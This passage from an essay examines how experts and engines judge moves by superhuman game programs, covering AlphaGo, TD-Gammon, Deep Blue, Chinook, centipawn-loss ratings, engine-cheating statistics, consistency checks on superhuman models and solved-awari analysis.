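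The shoulder hit turned out to be useful. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), written on the day of the game, connects it with two earlier moves. Move 15 was a small threat that professionals usually leave until much later, and never make without first extending along the bottom. Move 29 followed that up, and move 37 made the whole plan work, leaving AlphaGo with about 10 points of territory in an area where it had seemed to be giving territory away. Google DeepMind (2026) goes further and calls the move decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. This claim is hard to test, since AlphaGo might also have won with an ordinary move.

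KataGo provides better evidence, because it is stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo and had no part in the game. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a review on a Go analysis site, reports that KataGo would first make another exchange (a move and its expected reply) and then play the same shoulder hit. KataGo would therefore have played a different 37th move, but its analysis is still good evidence that the idea was sound and that the commentators' first reaction was wrong. It doesn't establish that the move was optimal, or that AlphaGo needed it to win.

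### Backgammon openings

Backgammon experts had a similar experience more than twenty years earlier with TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned the game by playing against itself, and they changed how they played as a result. In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their pieces, called checkers, around a track. A player can hit a lone enemy checker and send it back to the start.

For thirty years, almost every backgammon expert used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to "slot", moving a single checker to a valuable point where the opponent may well hit it. If the opponent misses, the player can quickly build a strong blockade. The program TD-Gammon preferred to "split" the two checkers at the back by moving one of them forward one point. Tesauro (1995) reports in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that a few top players tried the split after the former world champion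 Bill Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992. They had some notable tournament successes, others followed, and by 1995 the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

The analysis was a rollout, in which a computer plays the position after each candidate move to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. Tesauro also describes a roll of 4-4 from the final match of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, made the play that looked obvious, and three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon recommended moving two of the checkers from a different part of the board, and its rollout gave that play an advantage of nearly a tenth of a point per game (a normal win counts as one point). Tesauro reports that most experts accepted the result.

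Experts were revising their openings based on TD-Gammon's play before its results had shown that it was superhuman. Its latest version had lost a 40-game session to Robertie by a single point, which suggested that it was about as good as the experts. Kit Woolsey, one of the ten best players in the world, nevertheless considered its positional judgement far better than his own.

Part of this advice was later reversed. *Snowie 4*, a review of a stronger backgammon program from 2002, reports that the program favours the slot with 2-1 in almost any situation, which rollouts by earlier programs had never done. *Opening Rolls* had warned that this could happen. When an opponent hits the slot, the player who slotted is more likely to end up in a backgame, a difficult kind of defensive position. A program that plays backgames badly will therefore get poor results from slotting, even if slotting is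 right. *Snowie 4* describes the new program as much stronger at backgames, among other areas, which is probably at least part of the reason for the reversal.

### A bug that looked like depth

Experts can also give a program too much credit. Deep Blue was losing to Kasparov near the end of the first game of their 1997 rematch. On its 44th move it put a rook on White's back rank for no apparent reason, and it lost one move later. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, told UALR Public Radio (2014) that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, then switched at the last second to a completely different one. Boyd reports in a University of Houston essay that the designers blamed a bug.

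Nate Silver, who interviewed Campbell for his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, argued that Kasparov took the move as a sign of superior intelligence and that it badly shook his confidence. Kasparov did resign the next game in a drawn position, but Silver's claim about what Kasparov was thinking fifteen years earlier is much less certain than the existence of the bug.

Accounts disagree on which move caused the trouble. Finley, a journalist who reported on the interview, notes that some people place it in game 1 and others in game 2. He also quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who admired the move as a refined way of defending while ahead. Deep Blue was not ahead in game 1, so Seirawan probably meant a move from game 2.

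If Silver is right, one of the greatest players in history could not tell a malfunction from deep strategy. The confusion is understandable, because both produce moves that a human expert would not choose and cannot explain.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

In the fourth game of the 2016 match, Lee was about ten points behind when he played move 78, wedging a stone between two of AlphaGo's stones in the middle of the board. AlphaGo answered badly, made several more poor moves and lost. People called move 78 brilliant, and some still call it the "God move".

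Redmond had changed his mind by the next day. After reviewing the game, he was convinced that the move "didn't actually work", although it had somehow prompted a fatal mistake (Garlock 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). In a forum discussion, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, players identified AlphaGo's immediate reply as an error and gave a better reply on the neighbouring point.

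Later engine analysis supports Redmond. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo would keep a comfortable lead after the wedge, and Go Magic also concludes that Black was still winning. In 2018, Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, made the same wrong reply as AlphaGo, but Black still won when the program played on for both sides. Although this was only one game with a fairly weak version, it suggests that AlphaGo lost because of its later mistakes as well as its first reply.

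Lee's move 78 was an excellent choice against AlphaGo in that game, even though the idea behind it fails against the best reply. Lee needed AlphaGo to make a mistake, and the move led to one. If Black was winning whatever White played, then every white move had the same game-theoretic value, so move 78 was no worse than the others and was not a blunder.

### Tinsley's objection to Chinook

Sometimes the expert objects at once and is right. Marion Tinsley, the world checkers champion, lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995. In 1990 he won a fourteen-game match against Chinook with one win and thirteen draws. Schaeffer, who had created Chinook and was moving the pieces for it, recalls the game Tinsley won in *Marion Tinsley* (1996). As soon as Schaeffer let go of the piece on Chinook's tenth move, Tinsley looked up in surprise and said, "You're going to regret that."

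Schaeffer kept quiet, thinking that his program, Chinook, was searching twenty moves ahead and rated its own position as better. Several moves later Chinook rated the position as equal, then as better for Tinsley, and eventually Chinook's team resigned. Tinsley wrote in his notes that by move 11 he had seen through to the end of the game. Schaeffer says Chinook would have needed to search sixty moves ahead to detect its mistake.

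This account comes from Schaeffer's memoir, written after Tinsley's death, and one witness's memories of a great champion may become more flattering with time. But Schaeffer was describing a failure of his own program, and its evaluation dropped over the following moves, which supports Tinsley's judgement. The program's confident evaluation, based on a deep search, was wrong, and Tinsley, who had studied the game for most of his life, knew it immediately.

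### What counts as showing that a move was good

People usually defend a doubted move by pointing out that the player won, that a deeper search chooses the same move, that the move does better when a computer plays the position out many times, or that experts have started to play it. The value of each argument depends partly on how much it relies on the program that made the move.

Winning the game is the evidence most independent of the program's own evaluation, because the rules decide the winner. But one result reflects every move by both players. Suppose AlphaGo would have won 80% of games after a good 37th move and 70% after a poor one. A win would then be only 1.14 times as likely if the move was good. These percentages are made up, but any strong program will win many games in which it makes a mistake.

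AlphaGo seems to have done this in game 5. Lee's stones on the left were in trouble, and AlphaGo had a promising continuation, but at move 58 it made an exchange that killed its own group. In *Challenge Match*, a move-by-move commentary, Fan calls this a foolish choice for anyone seeking the best move, although AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning barely changed. The dead stones later helped AlphaGo elsewhere on the board, and it won. After the game, Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) described an early move, probably this one, as one that "looked like a mistake" but might have been creative and effective. The win doesn't show which it was. Fan thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game early.

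A deeper search by the same program is a much less independent check, since it uses the same evaluation and may repeat the same error. Google DeepMind (2017) describes a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line, which Go players traditionally regard as a losing way to play. It explains that AlphaGo judged it worthwhile to keep White's stones separated and went on to gain a winning advantage, but both points rest on AlphaGo's own judgement and play. KataGo's support for move 37 is stronger evidence because KataGo is a separate program, although it learned in a similar way and could share some of AlphaGo's blind spots.

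Rollouts fall in between, because the rules decide the result of each simulated game but the program chooses all the moves. Simulating enough games makes the error from chance small. If a quarter of backgammon games end in a double-value win and the rest are worth one point, results have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. With 5,000 games for each candidate move, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two moves is then about 0.05 points, which is small enough to confirm an advantage of a tenth of a point, such as the one TD-Gammon found for its 4-4. Reducing the margin to 0.02 points would take about 35,000 games per move.

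Playing more games in a rollout doesn't remove errors that come from the program's own weaknesses, but these errors may do little harm. Tesauro explains that TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but the positions it compared were similar, so the errors were also similar and mostly cancelled. The same should apply to rollouts when the candidate moves lead to similar games. It's less likely to apply when comparing slotting with splitting, because slotting leads to backgames more often. If the program plays backgames badly, the rollout will misjudge the difference between the two moves, however many games it plays.

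Experts' adoption of a move is good independent evidence only if they have worked out for themselves that it is better, and often they haven't. Backgammon experts adopted TD-Gammon's openings because of its rollouts and because early adopters did well in tournaments, but those early adopters were top players who would have won many games with either opening. Tesauro says experts accepted the program's choice for the 4-4 because they regarded its rollouts as the most reliable method available, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence from the rollouts. A consensus can prove little when everyone has consulted similar programs. For example, backgammon players quickly dropped the slot, but Snowie 4 later brought it back for one of the three rolls.

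Chess players have also come to rely more on computer analysis. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), written thirteen years after his defeat, Kasparov observed that players increasingly judged a move good if it worked, whether or not it looked right. This is a healthy attitude towards old prejudices, but in practice players usually rely on an engine to determine whether a move works.

### Remembering only the successes

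Move 37 is famous because the experts were wrong in a surprising way. Hardly anyone retells the many occasions when a commentator correctly called a program's move poor. AlphaGo's bad moves after Lee's wedge are well known, but mainly as proof of Lee's brilliance. Companies also have an obvious reason to publish their programs' most beautiful moves.

Because of this selection, nobody can work out from famous cases how often experts' objections are wrong. That would require recording every objection during a set of games, before the results were known, and later checking them all with the same methods. Moves 37 and 78, Deep Blue's rook move and Tinsley's remark are still useful because they show different ways a judgement can go right or wrong.

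Google's description of game 5 suggests that after move 37, people were more willing to suspect hidden depth in AlphaGo's odd moves. If people call strange moves genius when they win and soon forget them when they lose, a program's reputation for depth can grow even when its strange moves are no better than average.

### How much an expert's objection is worth

A made-up example shows why an expert can be a good judge and still be wrong most of the times that he or she objects to a strong program's moves. Suppose the expert objects to half of the program's errors and to 5% of its good moves. If the program errs on a share e of its moves, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an objection is right:

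P(error | objection) = 0.5e / (0.5e + 0.05(1 − e)).

| In 1,000 moves | Program errs on 2% | Program errs on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 | 200 |
| Errors the expert objects to | 10 | 100 |
| Good moves the expert objects to | 49 | 40 |
| Share of objections that are right | 17% | 71% |

The expert is equally perceptive in both columns. An objection always multiplies the odds of an error by ten, because the expert is ten times as likely to object to an error as to a good move. But the stronger program plays so many more good moves than errors that, even at a rate of 5%, false alarms outnumber correct objections. Most objections are right only if the program errs on more than one move in eleven.

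When experts object to a move by the stronger program, the probability that it is an error rises from 2% to 17%, so checking the moves experts dislike is a far better way to find mistakes than checking moves at random.

The table also shows that stories like move 37 are weak evidence. The expert wrongly criticises 49 good moves by the strong program and 40 by the much weaker one, so either program would supply plenty of such stories. The expert's correct objections differ far more, with 10 to the strong program's moves and 100 to the weaker one's, but people tend to forget those.

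Real experts won't catch 50% of errors and object to 5% of good moves against every program. As programs improve, their remaining errors probably become harder to spot, and their good moves may look stranger. Suppose a program errs on 2% of moves, and an expert catches only 20% of those errors and objects to 10% of the good moves. About 4% of the expert's objections are then right. Someone as perceptive as Tinsley would do far better. Against the same program, an expert who catches 90% of errors and objects to only 1% of good moves would be right about 65% of the time. Chinook was also still weaker than Tinsley in 1990, which makes his success less surprising.

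Bayes' rule can't establish how strong a program is, because the calculation requires the program's error rate, which nobody knows in chess or Go. It would be circular to dismiss experts' objections because the program is so strong, and then count the dismissed objections as evidence of its strength. Match results provide a little independent evidence about the error rate, since a program that regularly beats experts probably makes fewer or less serious errors than they do.

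### Whether people learned anything

If the strange moves of strong programs contain insights, people who study them should get better at the game. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for such improvement in more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the winning chances after each human move, and compared these with the chances after the moves the program would have chosen.

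A study found that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. The players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. This fits what players were saying at the time. After game 4 of the AlphaGo match, the American Go E-Journal quoted a remark that people had started to rethink moves they used to consider bad.

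The study compares different periods, so other changes in training or competition might explain some of the improvement. Shin and colleagues claim only that AI "may have improved" human decisions. A more serious limitation is that a Go program scored the moves. Professionals now study with similar programs, and a player who memorises the openings these programs rate highly will score better whether or not those openings are stronger. Ratings can't easily resolve this, because they might not change if all professionals improve together.

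Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people chess concepts taken directly from AlphaZero. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that might correspond to such concepts. They tested whether each concept was informative by checking that they could teach it to another AI system, and whether it was new by looking for features of AlphaZero's games that human games lacked.

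Four of the world's top grandmasters then each tried to solve some positions, studied examples of the concepts along with part of AlphaZero's search, and tried again on new positions. All four did better on the new positions. This is more direct evidence of learning than a historical trend, because the researchers controlled what the grandmasters studied and measured their performance before and after. But only four took part, and practice with that kind of position may explain some of the gain. The researchers also counted AlphaZero's choices as the right answers, so the result shows that the grandmasters could learn to find its moves, but not whether those moves would have helped them win more games.

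Playing people against engines at a fixed handicap provides a test that doesn't rely on an engine's marks. In 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, losing the first game and winning the next two, according to Lantz in *go lives*. Ke Jie had lost his two-stone game against Fine Art in 2018. Shin's result is what one would expect if the best professionals had learned a great deal from programs in the meantime, but the players and programs were different, and four games are far too few to measure an improvement.

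## Judging single moves without knowing the best one

A game produces one result but dozens of decisions by each player, so judging the decisions might reveal more than counting the results. Regan, a computer scientist who rates chess players by their moves, points out that a professional may play only 50 games in a year, but that these contain about 1,500 important decisions (Regan, 2012). But someone has to mark each decision, and in most positions nobody knows the best move. Researchers can use an engine as the judge, or look for answers that contradict each other.

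### Centipawn loss

Centipawn loss measures how much worse a move is than an engine's preferred move, in hundredths of a pawn, by that engine's evaluation. To compute it, the engine searches a position from the game to a fixed depth and evaluates its preferred move from the point of view of the player to move. It then evaluates the move the player chose and subtracts that value from the first. A player's score is the average loss over many moves.

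| Move | Value of the judge's preferred move | Value of the move played | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | +40 | +40 | 0 |
| 22 | +40 | +25 | 15 |
| 23 | +30 | −90 | 120 |
| 24 | −90 | −90 | 0 |

The average loss is 34 centipawns, nearly all of it from move 23.

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) leave out the first eight moves of each game and positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead. They also found that players lose more by this measure when one side is already well ahead, so they scale down differences far from equality. On their scale, going from an equal position to a pawn behind counts as a loss of 0.69, while going from three pawns ahead to two counts as a loss of 0.29.

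The game-theoretic value of a chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so centipawns have no counterpart in it. In a drawn position, a move that loses 30 centipawns may keep the draw, while one that loses 5 may turn it into a loss. Riis (2006) made a similar point in *Computer analysis of world champions* when he criticised the best-known use of the method.

### Ranking world champions with a weaker engine

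In *Computers choose* (2006), Guid and Bratko compared the fourteen world champions from Steinitz to Kramnik. They took more than 37,000 positions from title matches and had the engine Crafty search each one to 12 plies, or six moves by each side. Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss, but his positions were simpler than most. When they estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first.

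Crafty was rated about 2620, lower than many of the players it was used to judge. Riis objected that if engines were ranked this way, the version of Crafty used as the judge would come top by definition, because its moves would always match the judge's. Much stronger engines would finish below it because they play less like Crafty. He thought the same applied to the champions, and that the study had found which of them played most like Crafty. As an example, he gave a bishop move by Kasparov against Nigel Short, which he considered crushing. Crafty scored it as an error of more than two pawns and did not rank it among its twenty best moves.

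Other readers thought that Crafty was simply too weak to judge the champions, and some suspected that it would favour players of about its own strength. Bratko and Guid replied to them in a letter that appeared alongside Riis's review, using a simple model. Suppose each position has one best move and n inferior ones. The player finds the best move with probability p and the judge with probability q. When either of them misses it, each inferior move is equally likely, and the two make their mistakes independently. The judge will then agree with the player with probability

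p′ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/n.

With n = 10 and a judge that is right 70% of the time, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time get scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. The scores are too low, but they rank the players correctly. The third player gains nothing from being as strong as the judge.

On these assumptions, any judge that does better than picking at random among the eleven moves will rank the players correctly given enough positions, even if it is wrong 90% of the time. This is unrealistic because it assumes that the players' mistakes are independent of the judge's. Suppose the third player still finds the best move 70% of the time, but has a similar design to the judge and repeats its mistake in half of the positions where the judge is wrong. If the player's other mistakes all come where the judge is right, it now agrees with the judge 70% of the time and ranks first,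 even though it is the weakest of the three.

So the ranking depends on whether some champions shared Crafty's mistakes more than others did. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) tested whether a stronger judge would have changed it, and Guid and Bratko describe the tests in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*. The first test varied Crafty's search from 2 to 12 plies, which greatly changes its strength. Players were scored at each depth on 100 random samples of 500 positions, and Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of depth and sample. The next test used three stronger engines, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. At every depth, all three ranked Capablanca first, a control group of other players second, Euwe third and Steinitz last. Some players with similar scores did change places. Crafty ranked Karpov ahead of Kasparov, but Rybka 3 reversed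 their order, and Fischer did much better under Rybka 3.

These results are a good answer to the complaint that Crafty was too weak. They don't settle whether the ranking is right, because all four engines were conventional programs that may have shared a bias, which would also produce a stable ranking. ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* describes a later ranking by Jean-Marc Alliot, who compared the moves in 26,000 of the champions' games with those chosen by Stockfish on a supercomputer. Stockfish is a far better judge than Crafty, but Alliot still had to assume that its moves were almost perfect.

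The scores are much less stable than the ranking. Ten programs searching to the same nominal depth scored one position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca anywhere from −0.35 to +0.20 pawns. One reader of the original study saw that Kasparov's average loss was about an eighth of a pawn and scornfully concluded that Crafty should win a pawn from him every eight moves. Guid and Bratko replied that the scores only measure the average difference between the player's choices and the computer's.

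### When player and judge have similar designs

The games between AlphaZero and Stockfish provide a small test of how much a shared design matters. In the comments on *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Regan reported how two conventional engines evaluated the ten games DeepMind had released by then, all AlphaZero wins. The engines were Stockfish itself, running on much weaker hardware, and Komodo.

| Judge | Player | Moves matching the judge's first choice | Average loss, in pawns |
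|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Stockfish | 72.1% | 0.024 |
| Stockfish | AlphaZero | 57.2% | 0.023 |
| Komodo | Stockfish | 68.5% | 0.027 |
| Komodo | AlphaZero | 59.5% | 0.019 |

Both judges agreed more often with Stockfish's moves, so anyone using agreement to measure quality would have picked Stockfish as the better player, although it lost all ten games. Average loss slightly favoured AlphaZero, but Regan suggested that this might be only because AlphaZero won every game, and he considered ten games too few for any conclusion.

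A judge as strong as the player can also mark down good moves because it has different strengths. In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) studied professional players rated at least 2500, using a database of more than 100,000 tournament moves. For each position, they had an engine of roughly human strength choose a move, then compared both choices with those of a far stronger engine. The professionals often departed from the human-strength engine without playing worse. When they moved quickly, they departed from it more often, but the stronger engine rated their moves higher. Strittmatter and colleagues think intuition and experience explain this, though they acknowledge that the stronger engine can also be wrong.

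### Ratings from the quality of moves

Regan and Haworth wanted to express the quality of a player's moves as an Elo rating. Average loss leaves out useful information, because a best move is much easier to find when it stands out than when it is barely better than four others. They therefore used Rybka 3, searching to depth 13, to evaluate nearly all the legal moves in each position, and used a formula to turn those values into the probability that a given player would choose each move.

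The formula describes a player with two numbers. Sensitivity, s, reflects how well the player notices small differences in value, and a lower s is better. Consistency, c, reflects how well the player avoids large mistakes, and a higher c is better. (This is consistency of play, and has nothing to do with the consistency checks discussed below.) *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017), a blog post by Regan, explains the two parameters this way. If move i is worse than the best move by d_i pawns, after the rescaling described above, its probability p_i follows from the probability p_0 of the best move:

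p_i = p_0^(1/y_i), where y_i = exp(−(d_i/s)^c),

and p_0 takes whatever value makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Take a position with three moves, and two imaginary players whose parameters lie near the two ends of the range that Regan and Haworth found.

| Player | Best move | 0.1 pawns worse | 0.5 pawns worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (s = 0.07, c = 0.545) | 70% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Weak (s = 0.16, c = 0.43) | 60% | 32% | 8% |

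The two players choose the best move almost equally often, but the weak player makes half-pawn mistakes about sixty times as often as the strong one.

To connect these numbers with Elo ratings, Regan and Haworth collected games in which both players were rated near 2700, then near 2600, and so on down to 1600. They found the values of s and c that best reproduced the moves in each group. A new player's moves can then be matched to a rating. The relationship between these values and Elo ratings hardly changed between the late 1970s and the late 2000s, which they took as evidence that chess ratings had not inflated.

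This calibration is some independent evidence that Rybka's marks reflect good play, since players who win more get better marks. But Regan and Haworth used games by human players rated up to about 2700, so applying the scale to superhuman programs means extending it well beyond that range. In the 2017 comments, Regan mentioned an apparent loss of resolution above 3100.

The judge was also weaker than ideal. A set of slides on the method, also titled *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, recommends a judge 200 to 400 Elo points above the players. Regan and Haworth put Rybka at depth 13 between 2650 and 2700, so by that standard it was strong enough only for players below about 2500. Ratings from moves are also fairly imprecise. Regan gave error bars of 200 points or more in each direction for nine or ten games, while the results of ten games, with an even score and half of them drawn, would give a 95%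 interval of about 150 points each way. There are far more moves than results, but each move seems to carry much less information about a player's strength.

### Catching players who use engines

The same model can help to detect cheating. Regan explained that his cheating tests use the player's official rating, not a skill estimate from the suspicious games. The tests estimate how often someone with that rating would play the engine's top choice in the positions from those games. If the player matches the engine far more often than that, the games are worth examining more closely.

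Suppose the model predicts 150 matches in 300 relevant moves over ten games. If it gives each match a probability of one half and the moves are independent, the standard deviation is about 8.7. An honest player would reach 180 matches, 3.5 standard deviations above the prediction, only about once in 3,000 such samples. But someone who tests 30,000 honest performances should expect about ten to reach that total, so the statistic alone isn't enough to convict anyone. Real moves also aren't independent, since players follow plans over several moves. Haworth, Biswas and Regan (2015), in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, write that chess needs to limit both cheating and unjustified accusations of it, and that both had recently increased.

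A careful cheat doesn't need many engine moves. Keren (2026) measured this in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, using games between two copies of Stockfish, both reduced to a rating of 1500. A full-strength engine could supply White's move a limited number of times per game. It chose when to do so by comparing the immediate gain with the likely gain from waiting. Each average comes from a million games.

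| Help for White | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| One move, chosen at random | 0.51 |
| Five moves, chosen at random | 0.59 |
| One well-chosen move | 0.71 |
| Two well-chosen moves | 0.82 |

One well-chosen move is worth about 140 rating points, and two together are worth about 255. Human players would benefit less, because they are worse at winning from a good position. Keren compared the engine games with human games on Lichess at the same level and estimated that a human player would score about 0.63 with one well-chosen move.

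One engine move per game would hardly show up in the test above, because over ten games it adds at most ten matches, a little more than one standard deviation. A test that also considers average loss should do better, since the helper steps in where the player was about to lose the most, but ten moves out of 300 are still easy to miss.

Keren's experiment is also relevant to interpreting average loss. Because a few moves decide the result and most make little difference, two players with the same average loss could get very different results if one makes small inaccuracies throughout the game and the other makes one large mistake at a decisive moment.

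### What agreement with an engine shows

Using an engine to judge moves is circular. Agreement with a stronger engine shows that a player is similar to that engine, and *Chess Performance Benchmarking* says that average loss likewise measures the difference between the player and the engine rather than the player's errors. The judging engine records no loss when it makes the same mistake as the player, and it may record a loss when the player finds a better move than it does. In Bratko and Guid's model, a perfect player would score 70%, while an exact copy of the judging engine would score 100%.

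An engine's marks can be very informative about players who are much weaker than the engine. When Stockfish rates an amateur's move as losing three pawns' worth of advantage, the move was almost certainly bad. Stockfish's record in matches, where the rules decide who wins, justifies this confidence. Keren's results provide similar support, since White scored more points by following the stronger engine's advice. But an engine's marks cannot reveal its own errors, which are the ones that matter for judging how close the best programs come to optimal play. This circularity does not harm cheating detection, because investigators are looking for similarity to an engine.

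Sometimes, however, a judge's own evaluations show that it has made an error. It searches a position and gives its preferred move a value, then searches the position after the player's move and finds a higher value for the player. The two evaluations can't both be right, and a person can see this without knowing the best move.

### Checking for contradictions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. They look for a relation P between inputs that guarantees a relation Q between the true answers, even when the answers are unknown. For a system f the test is

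P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

If P holds for the inputs but Q fails for the system's answers, at least one answer is wrong. For example, Argentina can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

In chess, Fluri and colleagues used four checks. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. Swapping the two sides' setups and whose turn it is also leaves the evaluation unchanged. If there is only one legal move, playing it doesn't change who is winning. If an engine plays the move it considers best, its evaluation should stay about the same. The last two checks apply the recursion that defines a position's game-theoretic value.

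Leela searched 400 nodes in the tests, which is enough for superhuman play. Its evaluations range from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw.

| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
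| Sides exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Small differences are common and mostly harmless. Large ones are rare, but they still occurred for about 1,200 of 200,000 boards (0.6%) and about 200 of 400,000 forced moves (0.05%). When two evaluations of equivalent positions differ by 0.5, at least one must be off by 0.25 or more, whatever the correct value is. Leela did worst on the rotated boards, perhaps partly because they were random positions with only four pieces on each side, unlike the positions it usually evaluates. The other three checks used middlegame positions from master games. In one of these positions, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. Once the move was played, Leela put Black's chances at 0%.

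Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 nodes reduced the number of failures on recommended moves by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counts as a failure. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combined and altered the boards that had produced the largest contradictions. At 1,600 nodes, it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. A low failure rate on ordinary positions therefore doesn't mean that failures are hard to find when someone looks for them.

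The failure rate is a poor measure of playing strength. Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, one that evaluates positions with a neural network and an older one that uses handwritten rules. They let the older version search about fifty times as many positions, so that both were about as strong as Leela at 400 nodes. On recommended moves, the neural version's evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 5.1% of positions, compared with 1.6% for the older version. When the older version searched no more positions than the neural one, it was much weaker and lost most of its advantage in consistency.

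### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models current in 2023. They asked the models to forecast future events, so nobody could mark the answers yet. A forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and rewording a question should not change the answer. Predictions of a running total, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, should never fall from one year to a later one. Conditional probabilities should satisfy Bayes' rule. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation, meaning more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

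| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, based on their criminal records. For each suspect, Fluri and colleagues also made up ten variants with a better or worse record. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the suspect but granted it to a variant with a worse record. OpenAI has since replaced the models tested, so these figures don't show how often current systems contradict themselves, but the same method can be used to test them.

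### Why passing the checks proves so little

A contradiction proves an error because the true answers can't contradict each other. It doesn't show which answer is wrong, and the proof holds only if the rule linking the answers is correct. If a reworded question could reasonably mean something else, two different answers may both be right. A contradiction also doesn't show that a system is weak. Leela contradicts itself on hundreds of positions and is still far better at chess than any human.

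Passing the checks proves much less, because bad answers can be perfectly consistent. An engine that called every position a draw would pass all four chess tests. A forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance would pass three of the four forecasting tests, and a court that refused bail to everyone would never favour a suspect with a worse record. Fluri and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo did fairly well on bail because each record contained few facts, which made it easy to apply a simple rule, though not necessarily a good one.

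Improving a system on one check may not help with the others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations on that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but they rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. The increases may be partly due to chance, since there were only about a hundred reworded questions and fifty on Bayes' rule, but there is no sign that the model became more consistent in general.

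If a chess engine's evaluations were completely consistent, they would be the game-theoretic values. They would have to match the result under the rules in every finished game and, in every other position, equal the best evaluation the player to move could reach with any legal move. But checking every position would amount to solving chess.

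## How strong programs compare with perfect play

Marvin and Softwari, two awari programs of world-championship standard, played an eight-game match at the 2000 Computer Olympiad in London. People expected them to play almost perfectly. Two years later, Romein and Bal solved awari and used their database to check every move in the match. Marvin had chosen a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, yet Marvin had won 4½–3½.

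### How the less accurate program won

Awari starts with 48 stones on the board, and whoever captures more than 24 wins. Romein and Bal counted a move as wrong if it worsened the player's final score, even if it didn't change who was winning. They printed all eight games with the exact value after each wrong move, so anyone can add up the errors. A point in the table is one stone in the final margin.

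| Game | Marvin's wrong moves | Points lost | Softwari's wrong moves | Points lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | Marvin by 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 4 | 7 | Softwari by 11 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | two draws |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 8 | draw |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | draw |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | draw |
| 8 | 13 | 18 | 12 | 22 | Marvin by 4 |
| Total | 34 | 52 | 26 | 47 | Marvin 4½–3½ |

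The starting position is a draw with perfect play, so the margin of each game equals the difference between the points the two programs gave away. Softwari gave away fewer points overall and so captured more stones over the match, but a win by eleven counts the same as a win by two.

Half of the sixty wrong moves changed only the margin. The other thirty changed the result that perfect play would give, and each program made fifteen of them. One of Softwari's turned a win into a loss, which gave away two half-points instead of one. Softwari therefore gave away sixteen half-points and Marvin fifteen, which is exactly the difference in the match score. Softwari was more accurate when margins are counted, though Marvin was slightly more accurate on results alone. Neither difference means much, because even the larger one, 34 errors by Marvin against 26 by Softwari in 194 moves each, could easily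 be chance.

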